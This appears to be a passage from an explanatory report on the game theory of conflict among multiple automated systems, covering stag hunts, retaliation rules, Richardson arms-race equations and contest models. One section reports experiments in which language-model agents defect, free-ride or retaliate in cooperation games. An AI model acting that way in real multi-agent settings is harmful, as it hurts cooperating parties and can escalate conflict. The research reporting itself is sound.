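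The n-player result also depends on the form of the private errors. Van Damme and Carlsson assumed that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and said they didn't know how far the result would hold otherwise. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner later proved that, for any number of players and actions, only one outcome remains as the errors shrink toward zero, but that this outcome can depend on fine details of the errors. If every system reads the payoff from the same public source, and all of them know this, there are no private errors, so the argument doesn't apply and both equilibria remain.

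### How a few hostile players alarm the rest

A player may know its own payoffs but not anyone else's. The provocateur model in the previous section built on this kind of uncertainty, which Baliga and Sjöström (2004) had already studied without a third party in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Here, attacking means building new weapons. As before, an attack costs c, which only the attacker knows, and gains μ if the other player holds back. A player that holds back while the other attacks loses d. The two players' costs are independent. In this version every possible cost is below d, so a player that is certain of being attacked always prefers to attack.

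Suppose that d is 6, μ is 0.1 and each player's cost of attacking is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. Only players with a cost below 0.1, who make up 2% of all players, attack regardless of what they expect. Everyone else prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. But attacking avoids a 2% risk of losing 6, which is worth 0.12, and gives a 98% chance of gaining 0.1, which is worth about 0.10. Attacking is therefore better for anyone whose cost is below about 0.22, which is 4.4% of players. That raises the risk of being attacked, so players with slightly higher costs attack too, and the share rises to 7.1%, then 10.4%, and reaches 100% after thirteen rounds. Both players are then certain to attack, although 98% of players prefer joint restraint.

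The fear spreads to everyone when F(c) × d is at least c at every cost c, where F(c) is the share of players with a cost below c. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. When it holds, the risk from players with lower costs is always enough by itself to make the next player attack. Schelling's known risks didn't spread this way because none of his players was slightly more inclined to attack than the rest, so nobody would start attacking first.

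The spread can stop if players with low costs are rare. Suppose that the share with a cost below c is (c/5)² and μ is 0.7, so that about 2% of players are still hostile. With two players, the game then has an equilibrium in which only 3% of players attack, because too few have slightly higher costs to keep the fear spreading. If a third player joins with the same costs and payoffs, and an attack by either rival causes the loss of 6, the risk from hostile players roughly doubles. That is enough to restart the spread, so the mostly peaceful equilibrium disappears and all three attack for certain.

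### When talk prevents the attack

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two players exchange messages before they decide. The messages are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. Each player wants the other to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so each has a reason to claim to be peaceful and to doubt the other's claim. The messages can still be informative because players also want to avoid choosing different actions, and those with fairly low costs care about this most.

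- Players with moderately low costs say "hawk". Everyone else says "dove", including the hostile players, who hope to catch a peaceful rival unprepared.
- If both say "hawk", both hold back. Their messages show that neither is one of the hostile types.
- If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both attack.
- If both say "dove", players with high costs hold back and those with the lowest costs attack.

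Talk works here because it removes the moderately tough players from the group that says "dove". Without talk, fear of the most aggressive players spreads through the moderately tough players to the peaceful ones. A peaceful player still takes a risk when it trusts another player that says "dove", but the risk is now small enough to accept. A moderately tough player has no reason to say "dove" because it could no longer be certain of matching its rival's choice, and a peaceful player has no reason to say "hawk" because it would end up in more fights.

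With the first set of numbers, in which fear spread to everyone, both players now hold back 55% of the time. This rises to 80% if the share of hostile players falls from 2% to 0.2%, and approaches 100% as hostile players become rarer still. Baliga and Sjöström see Britain's 1912 approach to Germany over warships as an example of a sincere dove, and Hitler's signing of the 1935 naval accord as an insincere one. There is always another equilibrium, in which both players ignore the messages and attack.

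Messages help here because the problem is uncertainty about motives. They would not help if the danger came from a faulty warning system, since a program's messages can't prevent it from attacking by mistake.

The model doesn't cover larger groups, but an experiment on a related problem gives some reason for optimism. In *Group size and common value public goods* (2026), each participant had private information about the value of contributing to a shared project and could send the group a message before deciding. Participants exaggerated more often in larger groups, but communication still led to more efficient decisions at every group size. However, they had an incentive to encourage contributions, and none had to fear an attack.

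### When a larger group is no worse

Fear of attack affects a system's choice only if the system would show restraint when it felt safe. Suppose that attacking earns a payoff of 5 if all the others show restraint and 1.6 otherwise, while restraint still earns 4 and 0. Attacking is then better in both cases. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the systems play it once, they attack whether there are two of them or eight, even if they can talk to each other. Chupilkin's comparison of two and three language-model agents uses the same payoff ranking, so fear of attack would matter there only because the game is repeated.

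Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive only when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise it makes the other back down, as in the game of Chicken.

Even in a stag hunt, the effect of group size depends on how many attacks a restrained system can withstand. In the original example, a single attack reduced the payoff for restraint to 0. Suppose instead that restraint still pays 4 if one other system attacks, perhaps because each firm has a backup network that can absorb one attack but not two. Under the global-game belief, the chance that enough others restrain rises from 1/n to 2/n. Restraint is then worth 2.67 in a group of three and 2 in a group of four, so the systems in both groups restrain. In a group of five, restraint and attack are worth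 the same, and in a group of six the systems attack. If a system instead judges its rivals independently, the probability of restraint it must expect from each rival before it restrains falls from 0.63 to 0.23 in a group of three, and from 0.88 to 0.73 in a group of eight.

The next table gives the average payoff from restraint under the global-game belief for this rule and three others. Attacking still pays 1.6.

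| What restraint needs in order to pay | 2 systems | 3 systems | 8 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other system attacks | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| At most one other attacks | 4.00 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| The payoff is 4 times the share of others that restrain | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| At least one other restrains | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.50 |

The third rule makes group size irrelevant, as in Morris and Shin's version with many players. Under the last rule, larger groups are safer because each player needs only one partner and has more candidates. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) studies games of this last kind in which players don't know exactly how many others there are. It finds that players risk cooperating when they expect the group to be large enough.

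People respond to these thresholds roughly as the theory suggests, but less sharply. In *Viable Nash Equilibria*, Kim, Min and Wooders (2024) asked groups of 20 people to choose between joining a project and taking a 50% chance of €8. Those who joined got €8 each if enough others joined, and nothing otherwise. When success required at least 5 participants, 95% joined. This fell to 90% when it required 9, 72% when it required 13 and 43% when it required 17. Under the global-game belief, everybody should have joined in the first two cases and nobody in the last two. The participants were more trusting than that, although the screen preselected "participate", which may have encouraged some of them.

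Their results for groups of ten show that the effect of group size depends on how many participants success requires. When success required nine, only 37% joined in a group of ten, compared with 90% in a group of twenty. The larger group could still succeed if eleven people stayed out, but the smaller group could succeed only if no more than one did.

Theory may still predict poorly how behaviour changes as a group grows. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* reports that group size affected behaviour in a bank-run game in ways the theory did not predict. When the cooperative choice was risky enough, the behaviour of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups. If software behaves similarly, a firm that tests its defence program against a few copies could learn little about how the program will act in a network of fifty.

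## How one mistake spreads through repeated retaliation

In the stag hunts above, each system chose once. Defence and pricing programs deal with the same rivals repeatedly, so each can base its next action on what the others did last. Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of this kind, holds back in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. Two systems using it will both keep holding back until one of them makes a mistake.

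Suppose systems A and B play tit-for-tat and A attacks by accident in round 2. In round 3, B attacks in reply, while A restrains because B restrained in round 2. In round 4, A replies to B's attack while B restrains, and they continue to take turns attacking. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a lone attacker gets 6 and its victim gets 0, so each system now averages 3 per round instead of the 5 it would get if both restrained. They would do no worse if both attacked in every round.

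After one mistake, two tit-for-tat systems take turns attacking until another mistake breaks the pattern. If the system due to attack holds back by accident, peace returns. If the system due to hold back attacks by accident, both attack every round until the next mistake. When accidents are equally likely in either direction, each of the four combinations of attacking and holding back occurs in a quarter of all rounds in the long run. This holds whether the error rate is 1% or one in a million, although a lower rate delays the first mistake.

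### Rules that end the echo

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) compares several rules that recover from such a mistake.

- Generous tit-for-tat always returns restraint but answers only two thirds of attacks.
- Pavlov restrains only if both players did the same thing in the previous round.
- Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of each player's standing. A player loses its good standing by attacking without provocation and regains it by restraining. The rule attacks only when its own standing is good and the other player's is not.
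- Remorse restrains if its own standing was bad in the previous round, or if both players restrained.

The table shows who attacks in each round after A's accident in round 2, if both systems follow the same rule.

| Rule | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A | B | A | B | A |
| Generous tit-for-tat | A | B (67% chance) | A (44%) | B (30%) | A (20%) |
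| Pavlov | A | A and B | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | A | B | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Remorse | A | B | A and B | nobody | nobody |

Forgiveness is a disadvantage when the other side attacks on purpose. The generous rule doesn't retaliate against a third of deliberate attacks, and Pavlov holds back every second round against a rival that always attacks. Boerlijst and colleagues note that both do very poorly in a population of attackers. The contrite rule does as well there as ordinary tit-for-tat.

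Contrition works only if both systems record the same one as having attacked first. Suppose A holds back but B misreads this as an attack. B retaliates, and its records show the retaliation as justified. A's records show an unprovoked attack, so A retaliates too, and B counts this as A's second offence. The two then alternate attacks as tit-for-tat players do, and each system's own records show that it did nothing wrong. Contrition would not have helped firms A and B either, because B's program had no information about the backup tool's error. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant of Pavlov, Prudent Pavlov, that withstands both mistaken actions and mistaken readings.

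### One mistake in a larger group

With three or more systems, tit-for-tat has no single previous action to copy. Joshi's *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes* (1987) extends it to larger groups as a graded set of rules. The softest rule continues to show restraint if at least one other player did in the previous round, and the hardest only if all of them did.

Suppose that A, B and C follow the hardest rule and A attacks by accident in round 2. In round 3, B and C attack in response, but A does not, because neither of them attacked in round 2. In round 4, all three attack: A responds to B and C, B responds to C, and C responds to B. All three then attack in every later round, because each is always responding to the other two. The next table counts the attackers.

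| Systems | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Two systems that are attacking each other can stop after two well-timed accidents. A larger group under this rule generally has to wait until every system holds back by accident in the same round. If each system does so 1% of the time, the chance per round is one in a million for three systems and one in ten quadrillion for eight.

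The first mistake also tends to come sooner in larger groups. If each system has a 1% chance per round of attacking by accident, a group of n systems gets through twenty rounds without a mistake with probability 0.99^(20n). This is 67% for two systems, 55% for three and 20% for eight, even if no system misreads another.

A softer rule would prevent most of these collapses. Suppose each of eight systems shows restraint as long as at least six of the other seven did in the previous round. A single mistake then provokes no retaliation, which starts only if at least two systems make mistakes in the same round. The group has a 95% chance of going twenty rounds without this happening, which is higher than the chance that two systems using ordinary tit-for-tat avoid retaliation for as long.

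Another option is to extend Pavlov to the group, so that each system holds back only if everyone did the same thing in the previous round. After one mistake, all of them attack once and then all hold back again, however many there are. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* studies such rules. These rules share Pavlov's weakness, because when one system always attacks, all the others still hold back every second round.

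### Why reciprocity struggles in large groups

A group that tolerates one accidental attack per round also tolerates one deliberate attacker. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1988) asked whether any rule of this kind could spread through a population that contains deliberate attackers. Their model describes how behaviour evolves in animals and people, but the same arithmetic applies if firms copy whichever program earns the most.

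1. Chance sorts players into groups of n. Some always attack. The others are reciprocators, which restrain in the first round and continue only if enough of the others did.
2. Restraint costs a player c and produces a benefit B, which the whole group shares equally. Joint restraint is worthwhile because B is greater than c, but a player gets back only B/n of what it produces, which is less than c. Attacking therefore pays more in any single round.
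3. After each round, the group continues with probability w.
4. Strategies with higher total payoffs become more common.

Take reciprocators that follow the hardest rule. In the first round, each loses c − B/n compared with an attacker in the same position. It recovers this only if all n − 1 others are reciprocators as well, because otherwise restraint ends after one round. If a share p of the population are reciprocators, they do better than attackers when

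p^(n − 1) × (B − c) × w/(1 − w) > c − B/n.

The left side is the chance of landing in a fully reciprocal group, multiplied by the gain per round and the average number of further rounds. The table shows how common reciprocators must be before they start to spread when B is 1.5 and c is 1.

| Group size | 95% chance of another round | 99% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
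| 3 | 23% | 10% |
| 8 | 70% | 56% |
| 20 | 88% | 81% |

Cooperation can spread in pairs with only a few reciprocators, but in groups of eight their share must already be 70%, even when the average group lasts a hundred rounds. That figure assumes no mistakes. With a 1% error rate and no way to recover, it rises to about 81%, because mistakes cut the period of cooperation short.

More tolerant rules do not solve this. If seven reciprocators in a group of eight tolerate one attacker, the attacker gets 1.31 per round and each reciprocator gets 0.31. Each system would have received 0.5 if all eight had held back, so a system gains by switching to attack, and attackers become more common.

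Reciprocators spread more easily if copies of the same program tend to end up together, as relatives do in animal groups. Suppose that reciprocators are very rare, but that each other member of a reciprocator's group has an independent chance r of running the same program, perhaps because firms in one industry buy from one vendor. Reciprocators can then spread if r is above 2% in pairs, 18% in groups of three and 53% in groups of eight.

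A mistake spreads because players in this model can't aim their retaliation. When B stops restraining in a pair, all the harm falls on A, the system that attacked. When one member of a group of eight stops restraining, each of the other seven loses 0.19, so six sevenths of the harm falls on members that did not attack. Those members then have a reason to retaliate too. *When Punishment Pays* gives the same explanation for why reciprocity works in pairs but breaks down in larger groups.

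### Retaliation that can be aimed

Firm A can usually block B's addresses without blocking C's. If eight firms each play tit-for-tat separately against every other firm, a mistaken attack by A on B sets off repeated retaliation between those two, but the other 27 pairs are unaffected. Each firm has more chances to make a mistake, because it now takes seven actions per round instead of one, but each mistake stays within the pair where it happened.

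An experiment with people supports this idea. In *Think global, act local*, participants contributed to a large common project and could withhold cooperation from individual neighbours who had contributed less than they had. Low contributors then gave more, and contributions to the project stayed stable. Contributions declined in the control condition, where participants did not have this option. The effect did not depend on group size, and each participant needed information about only a few others.

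Players can also aim their retaliation by punishing individual attackers, but whoever punishes takes a loss. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishers provide a public good, so players that show restraint but never punish can exploit them. This may matter less once attacks are rare. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argue in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that punishers then have little to do and lose little by it. Punishers also lose less if they act together, and Boyd, Gintis and Bowles observe in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that people often gang up on free-riders when the benefits outweigh the losses.

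The harshest targeted response is expulsion. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expulsion can sustain cooperation even when the remaining members would prefer a larger group. However, it suits deliberate attackers better than accidental ones. If a group of eight expelled members for any attack, and each member attacked by mistake in 1% of rounds, the group would lose its first member after about 13 rounds, even if none were hostile.

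Systems can use reputation in place of direct experience, showing restraint towards strangers that have treated others well. It is unclear whether this works better or worse in larger groups. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* gives arguments for both. Members of a large group compete harder to be chosen as partners, but accurate information about each of them is harder to get.

Systems could also retaliate by degrees. Suppose each of eight systems sets its hostility, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the average of what the others showed in the previous round. After one accidental attack at full strength, the group's total hostility stays at 1 but spreads until each system acts at one eighth strength. Under the hardest all-or-nothing rule, the total would have reached 8. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* replaced all-or-nothing cooperation in the n-player game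 with adjustable levels, and found that reciprocity could then take hold from a much wider range of starting points. Reciprocity could still invade a population of constant defectors only when cooperation was close to its maximum efficiency, so graded responses do more to protect an existing peace than to create one.

### Does one defector corrupt a group of language models?

Experiments can test whether language models retaliate like any of these rules. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six play a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. Everyone sees all the contributions. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. Split equally, the target is 2 units per player per round. Players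 can't attack each other, so the closest they can come to retaliating is to stop contributing.

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models respond to others at all by placing one model among five scripted partners. When the partners never contribute, the group cannot reach the target. A tit-for-tat player that opened with 2 units would then give nothing more. The table shows the average number of units each model gave before and after the point when no further contribution could affect the outcome.

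| Model | Before the outcome was settled | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

The first three models do respond, but far more slowly than tit-for-tat, and they may have stopped paying because it had become pointless rather than to retaliate. Qwen3 gave more to partners that gave nothing than to partners that paid their share. Generous partners didn't make models generous either. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units on average when grouped with five copies of Grok, which overpays. In a group of such models, one defector would not set off the rapid collapse that the hardest rule produces.

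A single defection can ruin the outcome even when it doesn't spread. Six copies of Gemini never missed the target, but five copies with one Qwen3 reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3 typically contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which leaves the pool 2 units short. If missing the target carries a 90% risk of catastrophe, this cuts each other player's expected savings from 20 units to 2. The defection doesn't spread because the game ends before anyone can react. The group fails because the Gemini players contribute no more than their share. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok, which contribute more than theirs, made up for Qwen3's shortfall.

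Huynh and colleagues tested each condition in only ten games and told the models that the group "must" reach the target, which may have made them more patient. The players manage a climate fund and cannot harm one another directly, so their patience is weak evidence of how the same models would act in a military crisis.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, used a setup closer to the games in this section. Five copies of one model played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds per match, until every pair had met, and then repeated the whole cycle. Each agent saw the current match and a record of earlier ones with the names removed, so earlier matches could make it more or less trusting of everyone, but not of a particular agent. Pfeiffer, Rutte and colleagues showed that this kind of memory can be enough to maintain cooperation in small groups, with players basing each choice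 on their last encounter, even if that was with a different partner. But it can also spread a mistake from one pair to the next, because B may respond to A's mistaken attack by attacking C.

Jung and colleagues told some agents to be "resilient cooperators" that forgive occasional attacks, and measured how the mix affected behaviour. They did not plant any mistakes. When the agents ran on models trained to reason at length before answering, the other three agents in a group with two resilient cooperators showed restraint 9 percentage points more often than agents in a group with none. With models trained only to follow instructions, the other three showed restraint 10 points less often. These figures are averages, and one of the three reasoning models, Olmo, hardly changed.

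Agents also influenced each other for the worse. The resilient cooperators chose restraint less often when three of the five agents had not been told to cooperate this way than when all five had. The drop was 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 23.5 points for Gemma, with the other three models in between. The cooperators' instructions allowed brief retaliation, so part of the drop is behaviour that Jung and colleagues had asked for.

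How far retaliation would spread after an accidental attack probably depends on the model. In a separate two-player test by Jung and colleagues against scripted opponents, Qwen3-8B showed restraint 93 percentage points less often when only its opponent had attacked than when both players had shown restraint. It therefore retaliated against at least 93% of such attacks. If two copies retaliated at this rate and otherwise played tit-for-tat, an accidental attack would lead to at least 13 retaliations on average, compared with two under the generous rule. Llama showed restraint 28 points more often after an attack than after mutual restraint, so it would probably stop the retaliation but would be easy to exploit.

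These are small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Each attack in the game takes the same few points from the victim, so agents can retaliate more often but not more severely. In a military crisis, each side can respond with more severe action.

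## Arms races among two, three and more rivals

Most of the retaliation rules above chose between attacking and holding back, and an attack left nothing behind for the next round. Many hostile measures vary in size and accumulate. A firm that places probes in a rival's network usually leaves them there, so next month's probes add to this month's. The standard model of such a build-up comes from the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who began it as an ambulance driver in the First World War. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* set out his equations for two nations with arms levels x and y:

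growth of x = ky − ax + g

growth of y = lx − by + h

The first term is the reaction, in which each nation adds arms in proportion to what the other has. Here k measures the coupling, or how strongly one side's action changes the other's response. The second term is fatigue, the expense and weariness of keeping up an arsenal, which grows with the arsenal's size. The third is grievance, which drives a nation to arm even if its rival has no arms, and is negative if the nation is content.

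If two identical nations have a = 1, k = 0.6 and g = 1, their arms stop growing when reaction plus grievance equals fatigue, at x = g/(a − k) = 2.5 each. At that level, reaction adds 1.5, grievance adds 1 and fatigue removes 2.5. The level is stable, meaning arms return to it after a small disturbance. If both nations jump to 3, reaction and grievance add 2.8 but fatigue removes 3, so arms fall back.

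For two unequal nations, the race is stable if the product of their fatigue terms, ab, is greater than the product of their reaction strengths, kl. One nation's weak reaction can therefore offset the other's strong one. If both fatigue terms are 1, a nation with a reaction strength of 2 can reach a balance with one whose strength is 0.4, because kl is then 0.8.

Richardson tested the model on military spending before the First World War. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and assumed the two sides were alike. He also let trade offset arms, so that x became a side's defence budget minus its exports to the other side. The equations then predict that the combined budget grows in proportion to its excess over some fixed level. Combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £205, £215, £239 and then £289 million in 1913. A straight line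 fitted to the yearly increases puts the fixed level at about £195 million and k − a at 0.73 per year. This makes the race unstable, with the excess over £195 million a little more than doubling every year.

The fit is striking, but there are only four data points, and Richardson chose the line's slope and position to fit them. He also merged four countries into two sides, which left out the number of rivals.

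### Adding a third rival

With n equal rivals, each reacts to the arms of all the others:

growth of xᵢ = k × (sum of the others' arms) − axᵢ + g

If all n rivals have the same level of arms x, each faces n − 1 rivals at that level, so its arms grow at a rate of [(n − 1)k − a]x + g. Arms settle only if the total reaction, (n − 1)k, is less than the fatigue, a. With the numbers above, fatigue is 1 and the total reaction is 0.6 for two rivals but 1.2 for three, so with three rivals, reaction adds arms faster than fatigue removes them. The table shows each rival's arms if all start from zero.

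| Time | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 8 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 2.8 million |
| 10 | 2.5 | 32 | 25 trillion |

The model stops being realistic long before a trillion, because budgets run out or fighting begins. It still shows that the rivals' reactions no longer stop the race. When a = 1, a race is stable only if the coupling is below 1 for two rivals, 0.5 for three and 0.14 for eight.

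When the arms race is unstable, all the rivals' arms grow without limit together, and no one rival pulls away from the rest. The gap between any two rivals closes at the rate a + k, however many others there are, because the one that is ahead is held back more by fatigue and has fewer opposing arms to react to.

Goodwill is less effective at preventing an arms race among three rivals than between two. Suppose that every rival is content, with g = −1. Two rivals then disarm completely from any starting point, but three do so only if they begin with fewer than 15 units between them. Above that total, each one's reaction to the other two outweighs its fatigue and contentment combined, and arms grow without limit. An accident or false alarm that briefly pushed the total past 15 would therefore start a race even though all three were content. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed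 on aggressive intentions was defensiveness, which his model represents as a large k rather than a large g.

### How a system divides its attention

These results depend on the assumption that a system facing two equal rivals reacts twice as strongly as one facing a single rival. This is reasonable if the system expects to fight all its rivals together. But a defence team with a fixed number of analysts has to divide them among its rivals. If k in the equation is replaced by k/(n − 1), the n − 1 rivals together produce a reaction of k, and each system settles at 2.5 regardless of how many there are. The same happens if every system prepares only for its most heavily armed rival.

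Many systems probably fall in between. If the total reaction grows with the square root of the number of rivals, for example, three systems settle at 6.6 each, but four escalate without limit.

The coefficients are hard to measure. When Richardson extended his equations to ten nations for 1935, he set the strength of each reaction by his own judgement, after years of following British radio and the *Glasgow Herald*. A program's owner can read its reaction rule in the code or estimate it by testing the program against simulated rivals, so the coefficients may be easier to measure for programs than for governments.

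Richardson also considered nations that react to the gap between their rival's arms and their own. He called this rivalry, and regarded the original version as fear. The rivalry version is always stable with two nations, and stays stable with any number of equal rivals, because the gaps close and leave only grievance and fatigue, which balance at 1 unit each with the numbers above. Since arms races do occur, Richardson concluded that rivalry could not be their only cause, though he was sure it had some effect. The designer of an automated system can choose either version. A program that tries to match its rivals won't cause this kind of runaway growth, but one that adds measures in proportion to everything it detects may cause it as soon as its owner connects it to one more network.

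### Links that appear and vanish

Rivals watch some opponents more closely than others. In *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, Šiljak (1976) studied races among any number of nations in which the strength of these reactions can vary. He multiplied each nation's reaction to each rival's arms by a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the reaction at full strength and 0 removes it. He proved that a race is stable under all such settings if and only if it is stable with every reaction at full strength. Weakening a reaction also never raises any nation's final level of arms.

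A simple sufficient condition for stability is that each nation's fatigue exceeds the sum of the others' reactions to its arms. For equal rivals, this again means that (n − 1)k is less than a. In the general version, some nations can count for more than others in the sum.

When k is 0.6, the three rivals' arms grow without limit. If A and B stop reacting to each other, because they have allied or have simply switched off their monitoring of each other, the race becomes stable. A and B settle at 5.7 units each, and C, which still reacts to both, settles at 7.9. But C might now react more strongly, and Šiljak notes that his theorem does not cover this. In this example, C's reaction to each of the others could rise from 0.6 to 0.83 before the race became unstable again.

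The theorem suggests testing a group of automated systems with every system connected to every other at full sensitivity. If the group settles down in that test, it will also settle when some links are missing. A test of the current network doesn't guarantee stability if links are added, because a new link may make the group unstable. The theorem also implies that every participant needs fatigue of its own, since a single program that is not burdened by its countermeasures, and so never scales them back, is enough to make the race unstable.

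Šiljak obtained a similar but less complete result for a more general model, in which nations react to relative rather than absolute levels of arms. Both results assume that one nation's arms never cause another to reduce its own.

### Three parties with random reactions

Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues dropped that restriction in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, a working paper from Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. They also objected that Richardson's model forces each party to be equally hostile to all the others. In their extended model, each of the three parties has a separate attitude to each rival. The attitude can be negative, which represents friendship, and it responds to changes in the hostility a party receives rather than to the level of that hostility.

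Each of the 100 trials ran for 100 steps with coefficients drawn at random, including reactions between −1 and 1. Only 13 trials converged, meaning that the sum of all changes in one step fell below 0.0001. Many of the others oscillated, and some grew steadily without limit.

The 13% is hard to interpret because it depends on the range of the random numbers. Weaker reactions would have led to more convergence, and nothing ties the chosen range to real conflicts. The simulations also have no two-player baseline, so they can't show whether the third party made convergence less likely. A simple calculation suggests that it did. If equal parties react only to changes, two settle when each matches less than the whole of the other's change, but three settle only when each matches less than half of each rival's change.

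In Richardson's original model, two equal parties are stable when fatigue exceeds reaction, but three are stable only when fatigue is more than twice the reaction. Beckmann and colleagues give the two-party condition for three parties, and the example they describe as stable has fatigue exactly twice the reaction, which is on the boundary.

Their second reason for doubting the model comes from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. They measured each side's accumulated hostility by adding up scores from a database of news reports, which rates daily actions from −10 to 10. Each side's actions helped to predict the other's, as the reaction term requires. But a side's own accumulated hostility did not help to predict its next actions, although fatigue should have made it pull back as hostility grew. The fighting came in three bursts that matched the major military campaigns, and the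 rainy season interrupted it. Equations with smooth reactions can't produce that pattern.

This evidence comes from one war, and Beckmann and colleagues accept that the model may still suit the arms races Richardson designed it for. But if fatigue is as weak as it was in their data, the stable cases in this section would be rarer than the formulas imply, for two rivals as well as three.

### Slow reactions

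In the models so far, every rival reacts at once. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, added a time lag, so that both reaction and fatigue depend on past arsenal levels. Grievance can vary but never exceeds a fixed ceiling, because they assume that even propaganda can produce only a limited amount of hatred.

A race that would be stable without the delay becomes unstable once the delay passes a threshold. For two equal countries with constant grievance, the threshold is π/(2(a + k)), or 0.98 time units with the numbers used here. Hill's earlier estimate was three times as high, and Faria and Martynyuk trace the difference to an error in his conditions.

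The delay makes the rivals overshoot when they close a gap. When A is ahead, B builds up and A cuts back. Because both act on old information, they continue after they have drawn level, so B moves ahead and the process reverses. Above the threshold, each swing is larger than the last. The swings may eventually settle into a regular cycle or keep growing, depending partly on whether hostility levels off or accelerates as the arsenals grow. The ceiling on hostility does not help if reaction already exceeds fatigue, since it limits only the grievance term.

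The model covers two countries, but its threshold for equal rivals extends easily to larger groups. Gaps between rivals close at the rate a + k in a group of any size, so a larger group that is stable without delay has the same threshold as a pair. If each rival instead divides a fixed reaction among the others, gaps close more slowly and the threshold rises to 1.21 for three rivals and 1.45 for eight, so larger groups tolerate longer delays than pairs do.

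Automation shortens delays, which should help, but programs also build up and cut back faster than people, which raises a and k. If a program reacts a hundred times sooner and also adjusts a hundred times faster, it is no further from the threshold. Up-to-date information about its own arsenal would help more, because a race that is stable without delays stays stable when only the information about rivals is late, however long the delay.

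### Contests for a prize

Richardson described his equations as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think. Contest models instead assume that each player considers what its effort will gain. In the standard version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, n players compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an effort, loses that effort whether or not it wins, and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. A player with effort x in a total of X therefore has an expected net gain of Vx/X − x.

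Each player raises its effort until one more unit of effort adds one unit to its expected winnings. If n identical players compete for a prize V, each exerts an effort of V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. The table uses a prize of 100.

| | 2 players | 3 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per player | 25 | 22.2 | 10.9 |
| Total effort | 50 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Expected gain per player, after effort | 25 | 11.1 | 1.6 |

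As a group grows, its members together spend a larger share of the prize's value fighting over it, even though each member spends less. An observer who watched only one player would therefore see increasing restraint.

The fall in individual effort depends on a fixed prize. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) describes a two-player game in which the players produce the prize themselves. Each has the same resources, say 100 units, and divides them between arms and production. They then share the total output in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each puts 50 units into arms and ends up with 50. If more players join with 100 units each, the prize grows with the group, and individual effort also rises. With three players, each puts 67 units into arms and ends up with 33. With eight, each puts in 88 and ends up with 12.5.

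Worst-case planning reduces arming in this game. A player that prepares for a fully armed opponent chooses 41 units of arms instead of 50, because a larger arsenal would gain too little. If both players plan this way, each ends up with 59 units.

### When one side's arms lower another's

The game also shows that arming more is not always the best response to a rival's build-up. A player's best response is 35 units of arms against a rival with 10, 50 against a rival with 50, and 41 against a rival with 100. Up to a point, it is worth arming more as the rival does. Beyond that, the player does better to keep more of its resources for production.

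*Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (Tembine, 2024) extends this kind of contest to any number of armed groups. Each group divides its resources between arms and production and chooses peace or war, and war starts if any group chooses it. War destroys part of the output, and the groups fight over some or all of the rest. During war, by one of the paper's theorems, an increase in one group's arms lowers every other group's best response.

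When three groups have 100 units each and all surviving output can be captured, each group puts 67 units into arms. If one group raises its arms to 100 units and another stays at 67, the third does best to cut its own to 57. In Richardson's model, the third group would add arms instead. One group's build-up therefore does not always lead the others to add arms.

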